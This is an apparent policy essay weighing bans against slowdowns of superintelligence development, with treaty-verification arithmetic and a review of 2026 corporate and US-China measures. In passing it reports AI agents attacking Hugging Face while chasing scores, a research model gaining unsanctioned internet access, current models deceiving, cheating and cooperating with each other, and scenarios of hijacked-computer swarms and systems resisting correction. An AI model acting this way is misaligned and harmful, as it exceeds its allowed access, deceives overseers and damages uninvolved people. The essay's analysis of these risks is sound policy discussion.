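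A ban might also become harder to enforce. Miotti expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed to build a superintelligence, until monitoring may be impossible. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret training run. They would have a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of catching a run that lasts six months. If better methods shorten the run to two months, the chance falls to 36%. This is a reason to set up inspections early, but it also means that a treaty could fail when it is most needed.

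A country could forbid superintelligence without waiting for others. A June 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that Britain ban its development on British soil and then gather a coalition of other states. A British ban would do little to stop companies that train their models elsewhere, so most of its value would come from persuading other countries to follow.

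### Banning something that does not exist

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, replied to Miotti in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He argued that nobody has a test to distinguish a superintelligence from today's systems, or to tell which research leads to one, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw the best current models. He also argued that satellites would be little help in enforcing it, because a large data centre might be mining bitcoin, streaming films or processing shop orders.

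A law can forbid something that does not exist if it describes the steps that lead to it, which answers part of this objection. Many countries forbid human cloning, although nobody is known to have cloned a person, and almost everyone thinks scientists should not create mirror bacteria.

The steps that would slow or forbid superintelligence are hard to describe. Governments could limit the computing power used in training, forbid particular methods, or act against companies that say they intend to build superintelligence.

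Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, but a fixed limit on it goes out of date. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, and better methods cut this by two-thirds each year. After a little over two years, a developer could train it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a limit set at that level would no longer prevent it. The limit would have to fall every year, and it would affect more and more harmless work.

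A rule based on companies' stated aims would be simple to apply at first. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. But a company could change its description within a day. The word has also become less useful. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that American documents would call AI "super intelligence". A law against "superintelligence" that relied on that usage would forbid all AI.

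Rules about methods could address the danger most directly. Amodei wants limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if it were "fully unconstrained" (reported in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Such a rule could work without a definition of superintelligence, but it would require measuring how much research AI does, which METR found difficult even with access to Anthropic's private information.

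Kaplan's proposal has a similar problem. He wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems, so somebody would have to define "more powerful". An imperfect definition is more tolerable under his proposal than under a ban, because a harmless system it covers would only need approval, while a ban would stop its development.

Kaplan's deeper disagreement with Miotti is about the danger. He thinks computers have only the goals people give them, and that self-improvement reaches a limit, just as no browser can become so fast that it loads a page before you ask for it. There is a limit, but it may be far above human ability. Kaplan also cites the first reports of the attack on Hugging Face, in which he thought an OpenAI model had simply completed its assigned task. He wrote before investigators concluded that roughly 700 agents had taken part. Even if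 every agent was only trying to get a good score, they attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, so a system can harm people without having aims of its own.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Slowing development differs from banning superintelligence because it still allows companies to build it eventually. In July 2026, six writers, two of whom co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade rather than one year. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

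The proposal received far more attention when the head of a leading company made a similar one. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies must slow how quickly they make models more capable. He explained that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

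Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

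Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators also make the second step more practical, since a company is more likely to slow down if someone it trusts can confirm that its rivals have too.

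Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it too and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

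A company that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead over its rivals before it falls behind. Suppose it is six months ahead and starts working at half speed, while its rivals continue as before. They will catch up in a year, during which the company will have made six months of ordinary progress, so it will have gained six months. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so a company with a shorter lead needs its rivals to slow down too.

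### What people could learn in the extra time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when the open letter of 2023 called for one, because models then could not deceive people well or act coherently as agents. He writes that studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes a year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

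Amodei's comparison could also be used against him, because in three years a developer might look back at the models of 2026 and call them bacteria. His partial answer is that current models already show deception, cheating and cooperation between agents, so researchers have real faults to work on. It is uncertain whether their repairs would hold in a much more capable system.

Other supporters of restraint would use the time differently. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Irving, who wants a pause now, is looking for theory that shows which training methods are likely to fail. Kokotajlo also wants time for governments and the public to adapt. Adaptation does not depend on progress in alignment, since legislators could arrange a new source of tax revenue during a delay even if researchers learned nothing.

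If a pause froze models at their current level, each additional year of it would probably be less useful than the last. Suppose that researchers can learn 60% of what they need to know from existing models and the other 40% only from stronger ones, and that each year of work uncovers half of what is left of the 60%. After one year they know 30% of what they need, and after two years 45%. After five years they know 58%, and further years add almost nothing.

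This arithmetic favours slowing over a long freeze, because slower progress gives researchers more time with each new model before the next one arrives. It also explains why Bostrom would rather pause late, when there is a stronger system to study. But the missing 40% might include how a system behaves once it can resist correction, and researchers could then learn that only by taking the risk their work was meant to prevent. In that case, a long pause would at least postpone the danger even if nobody learned much, but people would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out new theory, which might reveal something that experiments on existing models cannot.

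### Trump's and Sacks's objections

Trump rejected the proposed slowdown within days, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Garekar reports that he called the companies' concerns a hoax, denied that robots would take over the world, and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. He acknowledged that some regulation was necessary, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but gave no details and argued that beating China would itself help deal with the risks.

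If somebody is going to build a superintelligence, Americans might reasonably prefer that a company under their own laws does it first. A country with a comfortable lead also has time to be careful. But a lead makes the system safer only if the country uses that time for safety, and a government that treats any slowdown as surrender never will.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect an established company from newer competitors. He added that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without "anyone else's permission", and had a selfish reason to, because it could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

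Trump found it incredible that business leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them, while Sacks thought the rules would make them stronger. Sacks's prediction is more plausible for rules with high fixed costs, which large companies can pay more easily. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his warning, so outsiders have good reason to examine his motives, though a selfish motive wouldn't make the warning false.

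Sacks is right that Anthropic could slow down alone, but the time it could gain is limited to its lead over competitors. Liability is also a weak protection against the largest disasters, because nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage. Such a company has no financial reason to prevent the part of the loss that exceeds its value.

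Some critics of Amodei want more public control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Tech Policy Press), Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the direction of a company that is winning. This objection is stronger against Amodei's second step than his first, because companies that agree among themselves how fast to go could also agree to protect their profits. A government that took part could prevent some of that, but it would have its own political motives.

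People who want rapid progress may also have a selfish reason to accept some restraint. John Thornhill argues in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke public fury and excessive regulation. If so, some delay now might bring AI's benefits sooner.

### The risk that others take the lead

*The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (Mindplex, 2025) makes a blunt version of the race argument. It notes that the 2023 letter failed to stop anyone, and predicts that a Western ban would hand superintelligence to China, rogue states and criminals. It argues that only a good superintelligence can protect against a bad one.

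The prediction about criminals is unconvincing for now, because building a leading system requires huge data centres and scarce chips. China is a more serious case. Miotti replies that no country has an interest in building something it cannot control. Whether a government agrees depends on how likely it thinks it is to keep control.

Suppose two countries can each choose whether to build a superintelligence. A superintelligence that its builder controls is worth 10 to the builder and −10 to the other country. One that escapes control is worth −100 to both. If neither builds, both get 0. If both try, each has an even chance of finishing first.

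If the chance of keeping control is 95%, building alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. A country that believes this will build even if it is certain the other has stopped, so inspections will not change its decision. If the chance of control is 80%, building alone is worth −12, so each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

If the chance of control is 80% and there is a chance *c* that the other country is secretly building superintelligence, holding back is worth −28*c* and building is worth −12 − 8*c*. Holding back is therefore better if *c* is below 60%. If the chance of control is 90%, *c* has to be below 10%. This means a government that is very afraid of losing control can accept weak inspections, while one that is only moderately afraid needs very good ones.

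These values are invented, and the example assumes that racing does not make control harder. But a hurried developer would probably do fewer tests, which is another reason to hold back. The example also treats China and the United States as single decision-makers, although a company might build what its government has promised not to.

Verification would be difficult even with goodwill on both sides. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but Kaplan is right that it cannot show what the chips are computing. A ban on all very large data centres would avoid this problem, but it would also stop a great deal of ordinary computing. A ban only on certain training runs would require inspectors inside the buildings, and governments would worry that the inspectors were stealing commercial or military secrets. Amodei's evaluators might show how to make such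 inspections work, but they have the cooperation of the company they are watching, which international inspectors might not have.

### What companies and governments have tried

OpenAI has twice paused some of its training. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, shortly after saying that it would slow Astra's development because of the model's hacking ability. It released Astra on September 3. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training has since run without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

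The pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most important work to fix a particular weakness. But they lasted only days or weeks, which gave researchers little time to learn how a far more capable system would behave. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and resume. ControlAI objected that the company was weakening its own ability to make such judgements. In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds.

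Trump's government has also held models back, despite opposing a slowdown. In June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Garekar notes that the government had to use export control law, since the United States has no law specifically about AI safety. The administration is evidently willing to stop a model when it sees a specific threat to national security, but has been much less willing to act on a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

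On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Even if they became binding, development would be more closely supervised but not necessarily slower.

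The United States and China also held their first dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The channel includes a hotline for reporting incidents, which could help detect unforeseen properties because an accident in one country might be the first warning of a fault in the other's systems. But each government will hesitate to report an accident that reveals what its companies are building.

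At another meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on advanced chip sales to China. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They also agreed that people should take part in major military decisions that involve AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

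None of this limits how capable a model either country may build, but it does give officials practice in sharing information about AI, which they would need for any stricter agreement. The chip controls help the United States keep the lead that would let it slow down safely, but they also give China a reason to suspect that talk of safety is meant to hold it back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei supported both cooperation with China and continued export controls. He reported that evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, and he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of self-improvement. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

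### What the disagreement is about

The dispute is only partly about enforcement, though enforcement gets much of the attention. If inspectors could detect every forbidden training run, Trump would no longer have to fear that China was getting ahead in secret, but he would still want to win because he does not believe that AI will take control. Amodei would lose one of his reasons for opposing a pause, but he also wants AI's benefits and believes that people can build it safely.

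The US government and the people who want a slowdown therefore disagree mainly about the danger, and better inspections will not persuade anyone who thinks there is no danger. Kaplan and Miotti also disagree mainly about the danger, although Kaplan wants more regulation than Trump does.

Miotti and Amodei agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. They differ mostly about what people can learn before one happens. Amodei expects research on successive models to make the next step safe enough, while Miotti sees no sign of a solution and would forbid the final step. Ball's objection also depends on whether anyone can establish that a superintelligence is safe before building one.

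Enforcement matters most to people between these positions, who think the danger is real but would not give up the lead without good evidence that others had stopped. In the example of the two countries, when the chance of control fell from 90% to 80%, the acceptable risk of cheating rose from 10% to 60%. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore make possible an agreement whose inspections would seem inadequate today.

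Researchers could collect some of that evidence while development slows. Amodei's plan would look much better if they used an extra year to correct the faults behind the 2026 incidents and the corrections held in the next models without further work. Miotti would have a stronger case for stopping if evaluators with full access still could not tell whether a model was safe, or if its successor showed the same faults in a new form.
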